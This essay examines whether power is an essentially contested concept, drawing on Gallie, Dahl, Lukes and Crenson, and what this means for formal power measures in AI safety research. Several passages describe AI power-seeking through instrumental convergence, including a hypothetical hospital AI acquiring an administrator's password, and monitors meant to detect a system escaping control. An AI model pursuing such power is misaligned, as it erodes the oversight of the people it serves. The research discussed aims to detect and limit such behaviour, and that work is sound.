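# Is power an essentially contested concept, and can there be one correct formal measure of it?

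## What the question is and the background it needs

Power, in its widest sense, is the capacity to bring about effects. Social scientists mostly use the word more narrowly, for the capacity to affect what other people do or what happens to them, and they have argued since at least the 1950s about exactly how to define it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, want a formula for power that a computer can evaluate.

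A hospital might let an AI system order supplies and draw up the staff rotas, and its managers might want a monitoring program that reports one number each evening for the system's power and another for the head nurse's. Before anyone can write the program, somebody must decide what the number measures. It could be how many different outcomes the system can bring about, or how far it can get staff to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Most people would say that permission to cancel a surgeon's leave adds much more power than permission to choose among forty brands of printer paper, even though it adds only one outcome. Anyone who agrees has already weighed outcomes by how much they matter, and people differ about what matters.

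Some theorists think that such differences will never end. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term *essentially contested concept* for a concept whose proper use involves endless but genuine disputes about what that use is. Steven Lukes counts power as one in *Power* (2005), the enlarged edition of his 1974 book. He argues that how much power people see in the social world depends on how they conceive of it, and that their disagreements about how to conceive of it are partly moral and political.

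### Dahl's definition and the seat belt

Discussions of power still tend to begin with the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 article *The Concept of Power*. It defines A as having power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right therefore has no power over them, even if they all do, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn at a junction where it usually goes straight ahead does have power.

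Dahl expressed this as a formula for the amount of A's power, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. In his example, a student named Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain long book over the holidays. If a polite request from the teacher leaves that chance unchanged, M is zero. If a threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming instead, the father has what Dahl called a kind of negative power.

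M is always defined for a particular act and a particular response. Dahl therefore held that a full statement of someone's power must also name its base (the resources behind it), its means (how the person uses them) and its scope (the range of responses the person can bring about). He also limited the definition to relations among people. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) compares Dahl's formula with a rival formal account, which treats power as the ability to restrict outcomes. Under that account, a person can have power even if there is no B, and most of the formal work in AI safety is closer to it than to Dahl's.

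Suppose a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, and drivers who dislike them buckle up. By Dahl's measure, the legislature exercises power over those drivers, because the law made them more likely to buckle up. In 1974 Lukes defined A as exercising power over B only when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Being safer in a crash is good for the driver, so by that definition the law is not an exercise of power, unless a driver's interests are simply whatever the driver prefers. David Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* recounts that Lukes later called this definition a mistake and cited seat belts, teaching and parenting as examples of power that can benefit the person subject to it.

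Lukes now agrees that the legislature has power over the drivers, but leaves open whether it dominates them. He suggests that justified paternalism may still be domination, though of a justified kind. A libertarian and a public health officer who know all the same facts about seat belts and crashes can therefore still disagree about whether the legislature dominates drivers.

They could also dispute whether power requires intention. Lukes objects that Dahl's definition includes accidental influence, and Baldwin replies that to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose. Ordinary English supports Baldwin, but Dahl's own text supports him less, because Dahl states that M is independent of what A intends. If a hospital system's rotas drive nurses to resign, though nobody designed it to, the answer determines whether those resignations belong in the evening's figure.

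### What AI safety researchers want a measure for

One use of a measure of power is to prove or detect power-seeking. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference make many different goals easier to reach, so a capable AI system may pursue them whatever its final goal is. This tendency is known as instrumental convergence. A researcher needs a definition of power to prove a theorem about the tendency, and a monitor needs a way to compute power to detect the tendency in an actual system. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, add that human power needs to be measured too. People may lose control through many small, unremarkable transfers to AI systems, and nobody can track the loss without some measure of the power people retain.

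People can lose power without noticing, so asking them whether they feel less powerful is not an adequate measure. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a person who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later the person follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone, though their goals have not changed and nothing felt like a loss. Oberman therefore measures what the person could still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser recommended, which can fall even when every piece of advice is good.

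Designers could also use a measure of power to penalise an AI system for gaining it. The idea has roots in work on side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed subtracting a penalty from a system's reward that grows with how much each action changes the system's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. A rota system that acquired an administrator's password would be penalised, since the password would help with nearly any goal. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) instead penalised the loss of access to states that would otherwise have stayed reachable.

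The most ambitious use is to make human power the AI system's own aim. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot's reward to increase with the power of the people around it. The robot does not try to infer what those people want, partly because human preferences change and are hard to identify from behaviour. Their measure of a person's power is roughly the logarithm of the number of goals that person could attain, so someone who can bring about any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that such an aim may be safer than giving the robot a direct account of what is good. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, do not claim that any of the quantities they study is by itself a safe aim for an AI system.

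All three uses would be easier if the candidate measures agreed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared a goal-attainment measure with empowerment and "goal revelation" in randomly generated, simulated one-step environments. Empowerment concerns how much a person's actions influence later states, and goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The scores correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. A robot built to put people in the best state would therefore often act differently depending on which measure its designers had chosen.

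### States, actions and a hallway with doors

Nearly all of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions and the probability that each action leads to each state. Suppose Ana stands in a hallway with doors to a kitchen, a library and a garden. These four places are the *states* of the model, and her *actions* in the hallway are trying each of the doors. The kitchen and library doors always open, but the garden door opens only half the time. When it sticks, she remains in the hallway. Once she enters any of the other three places, she stays there. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, so the garden door is no more likely to open after five failures than after none.

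A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "in the hallway, try the garden door". A *reward* is a number that represents how well things go according to some goal. Ana's goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the garden, 0.8 for the library and 0 for the kitchen. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that comes after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that Ana can expect from it, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

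With γ = 0.9, going to the library is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Trying the garden door until it opens has a value V that satisfies

V = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × V),

since half the time she is through, and half the time she is back where she started with one step gone. The solution is about 0.82, so she should try for the garden. With γ = 0.5 the library is worth 0.40 and the garden 0.33, and she should take the library. The doors are the same in both cases. Only her patience has changed.

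Rewards and discounting describe what Ana wants, but power is meant to be a feature of her position, which the hallway gives her whether she likes gardens or books. Measures of power therefore need a way to separate it from her particular goals, and they do this differently. Turner and colleagues' POWER is the average value an optimal agent could obtain across a probability distribution of possible goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to later states, regardless of its goals. Where several agents act at once, as with a robot and the person it serves, the model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions together, so the robot can lower Ana's power just by locking the library door.

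### Ranking some pairs and ranking all pairs

A measure of power here is a rule that takes a state of the model and returns a number. A simple rule is to count open doors, which gives 8 for a hallway with eight open doors and 2 for a hallway with two. Taking the logarithm of the count, in bits, gives 3 and 1. Both rules rank the eight-door hallway higher, but it has four times as much power by the count and three times as much by the logarithm, so "twice as powerful" means little until someone fixes the scale. The order is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Any such rule also gives a complete order of the states, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

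People can confidently compare the power of fewer pairs than that. Suppose that all doors now open freely. Ana can still reach the kitchen, the library and the garden. Ben can reach the kitchen and the library, and Cleo can reach the garden and a workshop. Ana has more power than Ben, since she can go everywhere he can and also to the garden. We can't rank Ben and Cleo this way, because each can go somewhere the other can't, and the same is true of Ana and Cleo. A ranking that leaves such pairs open is partial.

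Oberman states the idea exactly for Markov decision processes. One position has at least as much power as another if every future reachable from the second is reachable from the first. Equivalently, for any goal, the best value an agent could obtain from the first position is at least as high as from the second. This is the dominance order, and it leaves Ben and Cleo unranked because a reader does better in Ben's hallway and a carpenter in Cleo's. Oberman's own example of an unranked pair is a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one.

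To rank such pairs, one must add something, such as a value for each room. If every room counts equally, Ben and Cleo are tied, but if the workshop counts double, Cleo is ahead. A single-number measure assigns one number to each set of reachable futures, so it can compare every pair. If it never gives a position a lower number for having more futures, it cannot reverse the order of a pair that the dominance order ranks. Oberman observes that such measures therefore conflict only over pairs that the dominance order leaves unranked.

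Political scientists had run into the same divide without the mathematics. For Lukes, you have more power than I do if you can bring about every outcome I can and more, but most of the comparisons people want to make are between agents with power over different issues. Dahl considered the same test, in which one person's scope must contain everything in the other's and at least one thing more. He thought it the narrowest way to compare scopes. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that the two relationships are comparable.

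Dahl's work on the United States Senate has real pairs of this kind. With James March and Nasatir, he ranked 34 senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes between 1946 and 1954. Senator George was in the high group on foreign policy and also on taxes and the economy. Senator Green was high on foreign policy and low on taxes and the economy, and Senator Byrd was the reverse. By these broad groups, George ranks above each of the other two on one subject and level with him on the other, but whether Green or Byrd ranks higher overall depends on how much weight each subject gets. Dahl warned that even the separate rankings were shaky, because a senator who guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it, scores as high as one who leads it.

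### Two answers

The hospital's managers could draw either of two conclusions. The first is that the search for a correct measure fails because power is a contested concept. Most comparisons people care about are like the one between Ben and Cleo, where ranking them requires weights. The weights express views about what matters in people's lives, and reasonable people will go on disagreeing about that. Whoever installs the program therefore takes a side in a moral and political dispute, and the precise-looking figure it prints hides this.

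The other conclusion is that contestedness only means we must choose a purpose for the measure. Dahl already leaned this way in 1957. He thought a comparison was not arbitrary if it was useful for a particular inquiry, so one study may treat all Senate votes as comparable and another only those on foreign policy. By the same reasoning, managers who want early warning that an AI system is escaping control could give most weight to passwords, money and computing resources, while a designer who wants a robot to keep patients' options open would give weight to other things. Each could have a measure that is right for the task without needing a single correct measure of power.

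Whether people can settle on one measure depends largely on whether they can choose its purpose without restarting the same dispute. The managers may want the evening figure so that they can limit the system, while the nurses may want it so that they can limit the managers. Even with a sound method for each purpose, they would still disagree about which figure the program should print.

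## What makes a concept essentially contested

Critics who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils normally agree about what "painted in oils" means, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. When they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they often disagree about what a work of art is. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, noticed that such arguments continue even after the parties see that they use the term for different purposes. Each side still claims that its own use is the proper one and defends it with reasons and evidence. Gallie wanted to show that people who argue like this about art, democracy, social justice or religion need not be confused or be presenting their tastes as reasons.

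### A championship without a points system

Gallie explained the idea with an invented sport similar to skittles. Every bowler needs some speed, direction, height, swerve and spin, but each team specialises in one style. The sport has no official judges, no scoring system for the title and no end of season. "The champions" simply means the team that plays the game best. Each team has loyal supporters, while floating supporters move to whichever side impresses them. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own side the true champions because they believe it plays best. The teams therefore compete for the title and also disagree about what should earn it.

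Gallie remarked that a quantitative system would be difficult, if not impossible, to run in his imagined bowling championship. Suppose a judge marks each team out of ten for speed and for direction. The fast bowlers get 9 for speed and 5 for direction, and the straight bowlers get 6 and 9. If both qualities count equally, the straight bowlers win by 15 to 14. If speed counts double, the fast bowlers win by 23 to 21. Both sets of supporters could accept every mark and still disagree about the winner, because weighting the qualities equally is as much a choice as counting speed double.

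### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie's first condition is that the concept is appraisive, meaning that applying it credits something with a valued achievement. Calling a team the champions praises its play, and calling a policy democratic usually counts in its favour. The achievement must also be internally complex, as good bowling takes more than speed, though people value it as a whole.

Third, people must be able to describe the achievement in different ways, ranking its parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves. In the case of democracy, one person may put first the majority's power to choose and remove governments, another the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and someone else continuous participation in political life at all levels.

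The fourth condition is openness, which means that changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement in unpredictable ways. Fast bowlers might win acclaim on an alley that favours speed, and also for what they achieve on a bad one. In art, nobody can predict which new forms people will come to value.

Fifth, each party must know that others contest its own use of the concept, and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie says people use such a concept "both aggressively and defensively". He imagines someone calling a man a good Christian, and a listener retorting that the speaker must mean a good churchman.

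A term could meet all five conditions even if its users were talking about different things. Fast bowling and straight bowling, for example, might just be two sports. Gallie added two more conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones. One is that all the rival uses derive from an original exemplar whose authority every party accepts. The bowling teams all learned the game by imitating the same admired team, or tradition of teams, but each came to prize a different feature of its play. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and Gallie noted that many movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution.

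The last condition is that competition between the rival uses plausibly sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible. The fast bowlers, for example, would hardly have become so good if they had not been trying to win over the straight bowlers' supporters.

Gallie admitted that his real examples do not fit his conditions perfectly. Art has several independent traditions and no single exemplar, and he wondered whether rival uses of "democracy" do more to inflame conflicts between nations than to develop democracy.

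Gallie argued that an essentially contested concept must be appraisive for the dispute over it to make sense. He thought it absurd to prefer one classification of plain, many-dimensional facts to the others without specific reasons of evidence or method. A librarian can arrange the same books by subject, author or date, and has no reason to call one arrangement correct except for a particular purpose. When people appraise achievements, they can have a moral or aesthetic reason to put one feature first, because they want to persuade others of its importance. Gallie suspected that no purely factual concept would turn out to be complex, variously describable and open in his sense.

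### What "essentially" adds to "contested"

Waldron (2002), in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, explains that "essentially" means that the disagreement is at the core of the concept, though many legal writers use "essentially contested" to mean something like "very hotly contested". "Blue" is only vague, because people who argue about whether a greenish scarf is blue still agree about the clear cases, whereas people who argue about democracy can disagree about the clear cases too. Some think that if the United States is not a democracy, nothing is. Others think it a poor example because of its low turnout, lack of proportional representation and failure to empower the worst-off. Waldron adds that the concept must also be normative and internally complex.

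Ambiguity is easier to clear up than essential contestedness. If one person uses "bank" to mean a place that keeps money and another uses it to mean the side of a river, they have nothing to argue about once they explain themselves. Gallie thought that essentially contested concepts begin with some ambiguity, because speakers have different descriptions of the achievement in mind. He also called them persistently vague, because one proper use is no sure guide to the next. But the rival supporters in his example of a sport all claim the same title, so explaining what each of them means by it does not satisfy them.

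Gallie held that no argument can resolve these disputes, but that respectable arguments and evidence sustain them. He defended this apparent contradiction with the example of a wavering supporter of a team whose style lies midway between those of two rivals. One rival performs so well that the supporter sees more fully why he admired the original exemplar team, and he changes sides. Gallie thought the change justified, given what the man already knew and valued. The same performance slightly shakes the team's firmer supporters, and even supporters of the other rival, whose style is more distant, take notice. People can therefore recognise the force of an argument that does not convert them.

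Gallie accepted that the man's change of sides would not be justified if he could stay uncommitted indefinitely, but thought that life often rules this out. He also accepted that basic differences of attitude, which nobody can justify by logic, help explain why speed appeals to some people and direction to others. Unlike scientists with rival hypotheses, the supporters in his sport have no acknowledged methods for settling their disagreement.

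### Contested and contestable

A long dispute about a concept does not prove that the concept itself caused it. Clarke (1979), in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts*, distinguished two claims that writers often confuse. A concept is contested if people dispute it, and contestable if something within it, such as a conflict between the ideas it contains, tends to produce disputes.

People can argue for a long time over how to apply a concept that isn't essentially contestable, and a concept that is contestable can go undisputed. If the owner of a painting never lets anyone test it, critics might argue for decades about whether it is in oils, though the concept of oil paint isn't the source of their disagreement. Where one conception of democracy has prevailed for generations, hardly anyone may contest the concept, even though it remains contestable. Anyone who claims that power is essentially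 contested must therefore do more than point to decades of argument among political scientists.

Clarke also saw a serious problem with calling a concept contestable. If the concept itself permits rival uses, he argued, one person's eccentric use is as valid as anyone else's.

### Whether the claim undermines itself

The philosopher John Gray similarly warned that any strong version of the thesis leads to a radical and probably self-defeating scepticism. Suppose Maria holds that democracy is mainly about participation, and also accepts that democracy is essentially contested. She then seems to have conceded that no argument can show her use to be better than its rivals, so it is hard to see why she recommends it. If she thinks she has a decisive argument, she should stop calling the concept essentially contested. Christine Swanton maintained that some conceptions can be better than others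 even when a concept is complex and people describe it in different ways.

Gallie's example of the wavering supporter provides part of an answer. Maria can have good reasons for her view, including reasons that persuade people who already share some of her values, without having a general principle that everyone would accept. She is therefore entitled to keep arguing for it. But one conception of democracy could still be best even though people have no agreed method for identifying it, so this does not refute Swanton's position.

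People can also complete some tasks without first resolving the dispute. Gray (1978), in *On Liberty, Liberalism and Essential Contestability*, concluded that the contestability of freedom does not rule out a working definition of liberalism.

Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would treat their opponents' uses of it as a permanent source of useful criticism, and so argue better. He also saw that they might lose patience and try to eliminate their opponents rather than persuade them. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, takes the more hopeful view, arguing that the long dispute about the rule of law enriches the purposes for which people invoke it.

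### The exemplar and the loose label

Of Gallie's seven conditions, the one requiring an original exemplar has attracted the most suspicion. He needs the exemplar to show that the parties are arguing about one thing. Ernest Gellner objected that this brings back an uncontested concept hidden behind the contested one, and Michael Freeden objected that it presumes a correct starting point from which people later strayed. But if the exemplar is as complex and open as Gallie says, the parties may not agree on what it is or accept its authority. A liberal and a communist can both claim the French Revolution, Gallie's own example, but they may admire different years of it.

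One repair is to require something weaker than a shared exemplar. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, proposes that a word's ordinary use and people's existing commitments can give rival theorists a shared starting point, from which they can develop different concepts of justice, for example, without talking past each other. This explains how they can argue about the same subject without revering the same founding achievement, but it gives no reason to expect the argument to be endless.

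Other writers have used Gallie's label without checking his conditions. Waldron searched a legal database and found more than forty things that authors had called essentially contested, often with only a passing reference to Gallie. The list includes bankruptcy, boycott, motherhood and power. If the label only means that people disagree a great deal, it cannot explain why they disagree or show that they will never stop.

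### What survives of the thesis

The most detailed examination of Gallie's claim is Pennanen's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021), a doctoral study of more than 500 pages. It distinguishes four kinds of explanation for why the disputes never end. Most commentators look for the cause in the concept's structure, but others look to social practices, the concept's history or the nature of politics. Pennanen also divides Gallie's conditions into those about meaning (being appraisive, complex, variously describable and open) and those about what people do with the concept (mutual recognition, the exemplar and the value of competition).

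Pennanen examined proposals for a special structure that would guarantee endless dispute over a concept. He found that none succeeds, and he concludes that no concept is essentially contested simply as a concept. Essential contestedness can still describe a particular way of using concepts, in which people who acknowledge a common and important human problem present their use of a term as the best solution and try to persuade one another, and their disagreement is reasonable on both sides. They need not share exactly the same concept.

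The same term can therefore be essentially contested in one setting and not in another. A researcher may record a country as democratic in a table because it held competitive elections that year, and nobody needs to object. The term becomes contested when a campaigner says the country is not a real democracy because the poor have no influence.

### Checking power against the conditions

Gallie's main examples of essentially contested concepts were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. Later writers, including Lukes, extended the idea to power.

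It is doubtful whether power is appraisive. Calling someone a champion or democratic credits them with an achievement, but saying that a kidnapper has power over a hostage does not. Some later commentators also allow negative appraisal, which would admit "domination", a word that normally expresses reproach. "Power" can be used with approval, disapproval or neither. People praise a scheme for giving patients more power and complain that a minister has too much, and the word seems to mean the same in both cases.

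If power is only a fact about who can bring about what, Gallie would think it absurd to insist on one way of classifying it, except for reasons of evidence or method. Clarke reports a related objection by K. I. Macdonald, who argued in 1976 that disputes about power come from differences in people's values, not from the concept of power itself.

Power is internally complex, and Dahl, for example, separates its base, means and scope. But Gallie required the complexity to belong to an achievement that people value as a whole, and few people value power in that way.

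Power is also variously describable, since observers who give priority to different subjects will rank Senators Green and Byrd differently. This is the condition power meets most clearly, and it raises the same weighting problem as the marks for speed and direction.

Openness is harder to judge. Gallie's condition requires that the standard for having power has changed. New means of power keep appearing, but they do not show this on their own. Nobody in 1957 could have predicted how the owner of a social network might influence voters, yet Dahl's formula would treat that owner as it would a newspaper proprietor.

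Theorists of power recognise and respond to each other's uses of the term, as Baldwin and Lukes do on the role of intention, but most other speakers don't. A nurse who says that the ward manager has power over the rota is rarely defending one definition against another.

Power has no obvious exemplar in Gallie's sense, meaning an example with authority for all the disputants because each is trying to carry on its achievement in the best possible way. Lukes points to standard cases that everyone accepts, such as a master's power over slaves. These help to show that the disputants share a subject, but they don't have that kind of authority.

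For the same reason, competition between conceptions of power has no original achievement to sustain. This competition may still improve the theory of power, as Lukes's retreat from his 1974 definition suggests.

Power is therefore not a model case of Gallie's essentially contested concepts, but on Pennanen's account some uses of the word may still be contested. A technician at the hospital may use "power" as the heading for a column that counts the AI system's passwords, and colleagues can accept the heading without a quarrel. When nurses and managers argue about whether the system has too much power, they are using the word to settle how the hospital should be run, and that argument could go on much as Gallie described.

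## The argument that power is essentially contested

Lukes argued in 1974 that power is essentially contested because nobody can define or apply the concept without relying on values. People may do this without noticing. For example, someone who counts how often each faction on a town council wins a vote will probably think of the count as plain description. Lukes did not test power against Gallie's seven conditions, most of which it meets badly.

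### From affecting people to taking sides

Lukes starts from an idea he finds behind all talk of power, that A in some way affects B. But people affect one another constantly, mostly in trivial ways. Lukes points out that he moves air currents whenever he speaks. Anyone studying power in society therefore needs a standard for picking out the significant effects. In 1974 his standard was harm to B's interests, so the seat-belt law did not count as an exercise of power.

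The concept of interests brings in values. To say that a bus route is in the villagers' interests is to give a reason for running it, although its cost may be a stronger reason against. People with different moral and political outlooks also have different ideas of what is in someone's interests, so they will disagree about when A has exercised power over B. In steps, the argument is:

1. All talk of power rests on the idea that A affects B.
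2. To apply that idea, people need a standard for which effects are significant, and the standard is whether the effects go against B's interests.
3. Every account of B's interests depends on moral or political values.
4. There is no neutral ground from which to decide which account is correct.
5. Therefore everyone who applies the concept of power takes a moral or political side, and disputes about how to apply it have no end.

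Lukes argued for the first three steps but said little to defend the fourth, except that anyone who joins such a dispute is already engaging in politics.

Lukes also accepted that other theorists could reasonably choose a different standard of significance. The sociologist Talcott Parsons defined power as the capacity to get members of an organisation to meet obligations that they accept as legitimate because they serve collective goals, so a bare threat did not count as power. The philosopher Hannah Arendt thought of power as people's ability to act together, and so could call tyranny the most violent and least powerful form of government. Lukes thought both definitions defensible but less useful than his own. He argued that they leave out the conflict between those who have power and those subject to it, whereas he could describe all the cooperation that interested Parsons and Arendt as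 "influence".

### Three counts of the same city

Lukes distinguished three conceptions of interests, using labels he admitted were extremely crude. On the liberal conception, people's interests are what they actually want, as shown by the policies they support when they take part in politics. The reformist conception also includes wants that the political system has deflected or hidden. On the radical conception, the system may have shaped people's wants against their interests, in which case their interests are what they would want if they could choose.

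Lukes matched each conception of power with a way of studying it. Dahl and his colleagues, who held a liberal conception, looked at who won when groups openly disagreed about a decision. Their critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep a grievance from reaching the point of decision. Lukes added the power to prevent people from having a grievance in the first place.

His main example comes from *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities took so long to make an issue of their dirty air. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago passed a law to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong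 party organisation when it passed its law.

Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue of air pollution from arising for a long time. When campaigners did raise it, company executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. One campaigner thought a fight might have achieved something. The company even influenced the content of the law Gary finally passed, without taking any action on it.

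Suppose that Gary had 1,000 residents. Ten petitioned the council about the smoke, 200 complained about it only to their neighbours, and 790 never mentioned it. Suppose also that all 1,000 would have chosen clean air if they had been well informed and their jobs had been safe. The smoke went against the interests of ten people on the liberal conception, 210 on the reformist conception, and all 1,000 on the radical conception.

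Three investigators could accept all these facts, including what the silent 790 would have chosen, and still report different numbers of people harmed. But the number harmed does not settle whether the company exercised power over them. An investigator who held the radical conception of interests, but who also thought that exercising power requires doing something, would find that 1,000 people breathed smoke against their interests and that US Steel exercised no power over them. One who studied only open conflicts over decisions might not even conclude that the company defeated the ten petitioners, because it never publicly opposed them.

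Lukes held that to show a silent company exercised power, one needs evidence that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and an account of how the company prevented it. He thought Crenson had supplied both. There was good reason to think people would rather not be poisoned, and East Chicago, where no single company dominated, showed what similar people did. The mechanism was the company's reputation, which discouraged people from raising the issue. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry was thought powerful.

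### How much depends on significance

Some statements about power do not need a standard of significance. Whether US Steel could have closed its mill in a given month is a factual question. Lukes agreed in 2005 that such questions about particular outcomes are clear-cut, though the answers can be wrong because they rest on guesses about circumstances that have not arisen. Likewise, one can use Dahl's formula to score the teacher's threat without deciding whether reading the book is good for Jones.

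The difficulty comes when people add up someone's powers or compare them with another person's. Suppose one judge can choose among twenty different prison terms, while another can choose only between ten years in prison and death. Counting options would rank the first judge higher, but Lukes expects most people to say that the second has greater power, because of how much a death sentence matters to the defendant.

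He lists further questions that the concept of power leaves open. One is how to weigh the ability to affect many people slightly against the ability to affect a few deeply. Another is how to weigh the ability to help others against the ability to harm them. Answering these questions requires a convention, a background theory or a judgment about the particular case.

The requirement that power go against B's interests is much weaker, as the seat-belt law showed. In 1974 Lukes asked what to say when A overrides B's present wishes for the sake of B's real interests. One answer was that A has power over B only until B recognises those interests. The other was that everyone has a real interest in their own autonomy, so overriding B's wishes can never be in B's real interests. Lukes preferred the first, though he saw that it could seem to give tyrants a paternalist excuse. To prevent this, he insisted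 that B must identify their own real interests, choosing independently of A's power.

Lukes later dropped the requirement. This removes the suggestion that anyone who has power over others is wronging them, but not the need to weigh effects. If an orchestra's manager can dismiss players and its conductor can only shape how they play, people must decide how much a job matters compared with a performance before they can say who has more power. The second step of the argument is therefore wrong as Lukes first stated it, but a narrower version holds for comparisons of overall power.

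### Whose account of interests

An account of interests can easily be *value-free*, meaning that it contains no evaluative terms, without being *value-neutral*, meaning that it favours no side among competing values. For example, the rule "Count the residents who petitioned the council" is value-free, but it isn't value-neutral because it ignores residents who cared about the smoke but had no time to petition or no hope of success. Values can therefore affect the result even when nobody applying the rule makes a value judgment. The third step of the argument is plausible only if it is about value-neutrality.

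The political scientist Nelson Polsby relied on what people say and do because he wanted claims about power to be testable. He thought that if researchers could assign real interests to a class of people, they could accuse its members of "false consciousness" whenever they disagreed, and no evidence would ever count against the theory. Lukes replied that power isn't necessarily absent just because it is hard to show. Polsby's method is easier to check, but it can't detect a grievance that someone has prevented.

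Lukes also thought that evidence could bear on what people would want if they were free to choose. He suggested looking at how they behave when those in power loosen their hold, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968. He also noted that Untouchables in India had at various times converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered hope of escape from caste discrimination. Some regarded the caste system as an example of genuine agreement on values very different from those of most outsiders, but Lukes took the conversions as evidence, though not conclusive, that Untouchables had earlier accepted a low position because of power.

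Such evidence narrows the dispute but doesn't end it. An early critic, Ted Benton, objected that an observer still has to decide which imaginary conditions reveal a person's real interests. In Gary, one researcher might ask what a steelworker would choose if he knew what the smoke did to his lungs. Another might also assume that his job would be safe, and a third that he had grown up in a town without a steel mill. Choosing among these questions isn't a factual matter, even though each may have a factual answer.

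In 1974 Lukes assumed that pollution could be controlled without losing jobs. If it could not, a well-informed steelworker might choose the smoke, and on the radical conception the smoke would then no longer be against his interests. In 2005 Lukes described another conception, on which a person's interests include health, shelter, an unpolluted environment and other basic conditions of a satisfactory life, whatever the person prefers. On this conception the smoke harms the steelworker even if he chooses it. Lukes also held that a steelworker forced to choose between clean air and employment has a real interest in not having to make that choice. Avoiding it would require pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town lost out.

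Lukes then conceded that what counts as someone's real interests depends on the researcher's explanatory purpose, framework and methods, all of which need justifying. He did not think any one list of interests could settle every moral conflict. But a doctor studying lung disease and an economist studying wages can use different conceptions of interests without being rivals. Lukes quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Peter Morriss, that the CIA and a fervent democrat want to know different things about a society's power. The doctor and the economist become rivals if the city asks them both whether US Steel had too much power over its workers.

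Moreover, a claim about power can depend on a value that practically everyone shares. Lukes says it is scarcely disputable that people have an interest in not being poisoned, which is the value judgment in the Gary case. He also says that nobody now seriously doubts that slavery and apartheid are forms of domination. The argument therefore establishes that disputes about power will be endless only for cases where reasonable people disagree about the values involved, and it does not establish how often they do.

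### Power as responsibility

The political theorist William Connolly reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974). He argued that saying someone has power over others means holding that person responsible for what happens to them. The criteria for having power therefore depend on our judgments about responsibility, and since people with different moral views disagree about who is responsible for what, they will also disagree about who has power. This would help explain why a company accused of running a town usually denies it, even when nobody claims it broke a law.

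Lukes made a similar connection in the same year. He thought that we identify where power lies in order to hold particular agents responsible for the consequences of what they do or fail to do. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its scientists did not know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power over smokers before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful, because they could not have known.

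Lukes's later example was housing in large cities. Rents may be unaffordable because thousands of tenants, lenders, builders and planners each pursue their own ends, though none of them intends the result. Lukes would call this a structural problem, but he would also say that politicians who could improve the situation and don't are powerful, because they are responsible. Someone who thinks governments should stay out of the housing market might agree about what the politicians could do but deny that they are responsible for the rents.

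However, responsibility often seems to depend on power, instead of the other way round. A person accused of failing to prevent a fire can answer that they were locked in another building, which is an excuse because it shows that they could not have prevented it. The excuse would be useless if we had to decide whether to blame them before we could know whether they had the power to prevent the fire. Lukes, discussing this objection, accepts that people can deny responsibility by showing that they lacked power. But he argues that when many influences are at work, people have to decide which to focus on, and that in doing so they judge whom they can hold responsible.

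This argument works better for failures to act than for abilities. Countless people, including the residents of East Chicago, failed to clean Gary's air, and US Steel's failure stands out only because we have some idea of who should have acted. But whether the company was able to install cleaner furnaces did not depend on what anyone thought it ought to do. Similarly, the hospital's managers may disagree about whether software can be responsible for anything, or whether only the people who installed it can be. The AI system's ability to cancel a surgeon's leave is the same whichever view they take, and a monitoring program could report that ability.

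### Whether the concept is to blame

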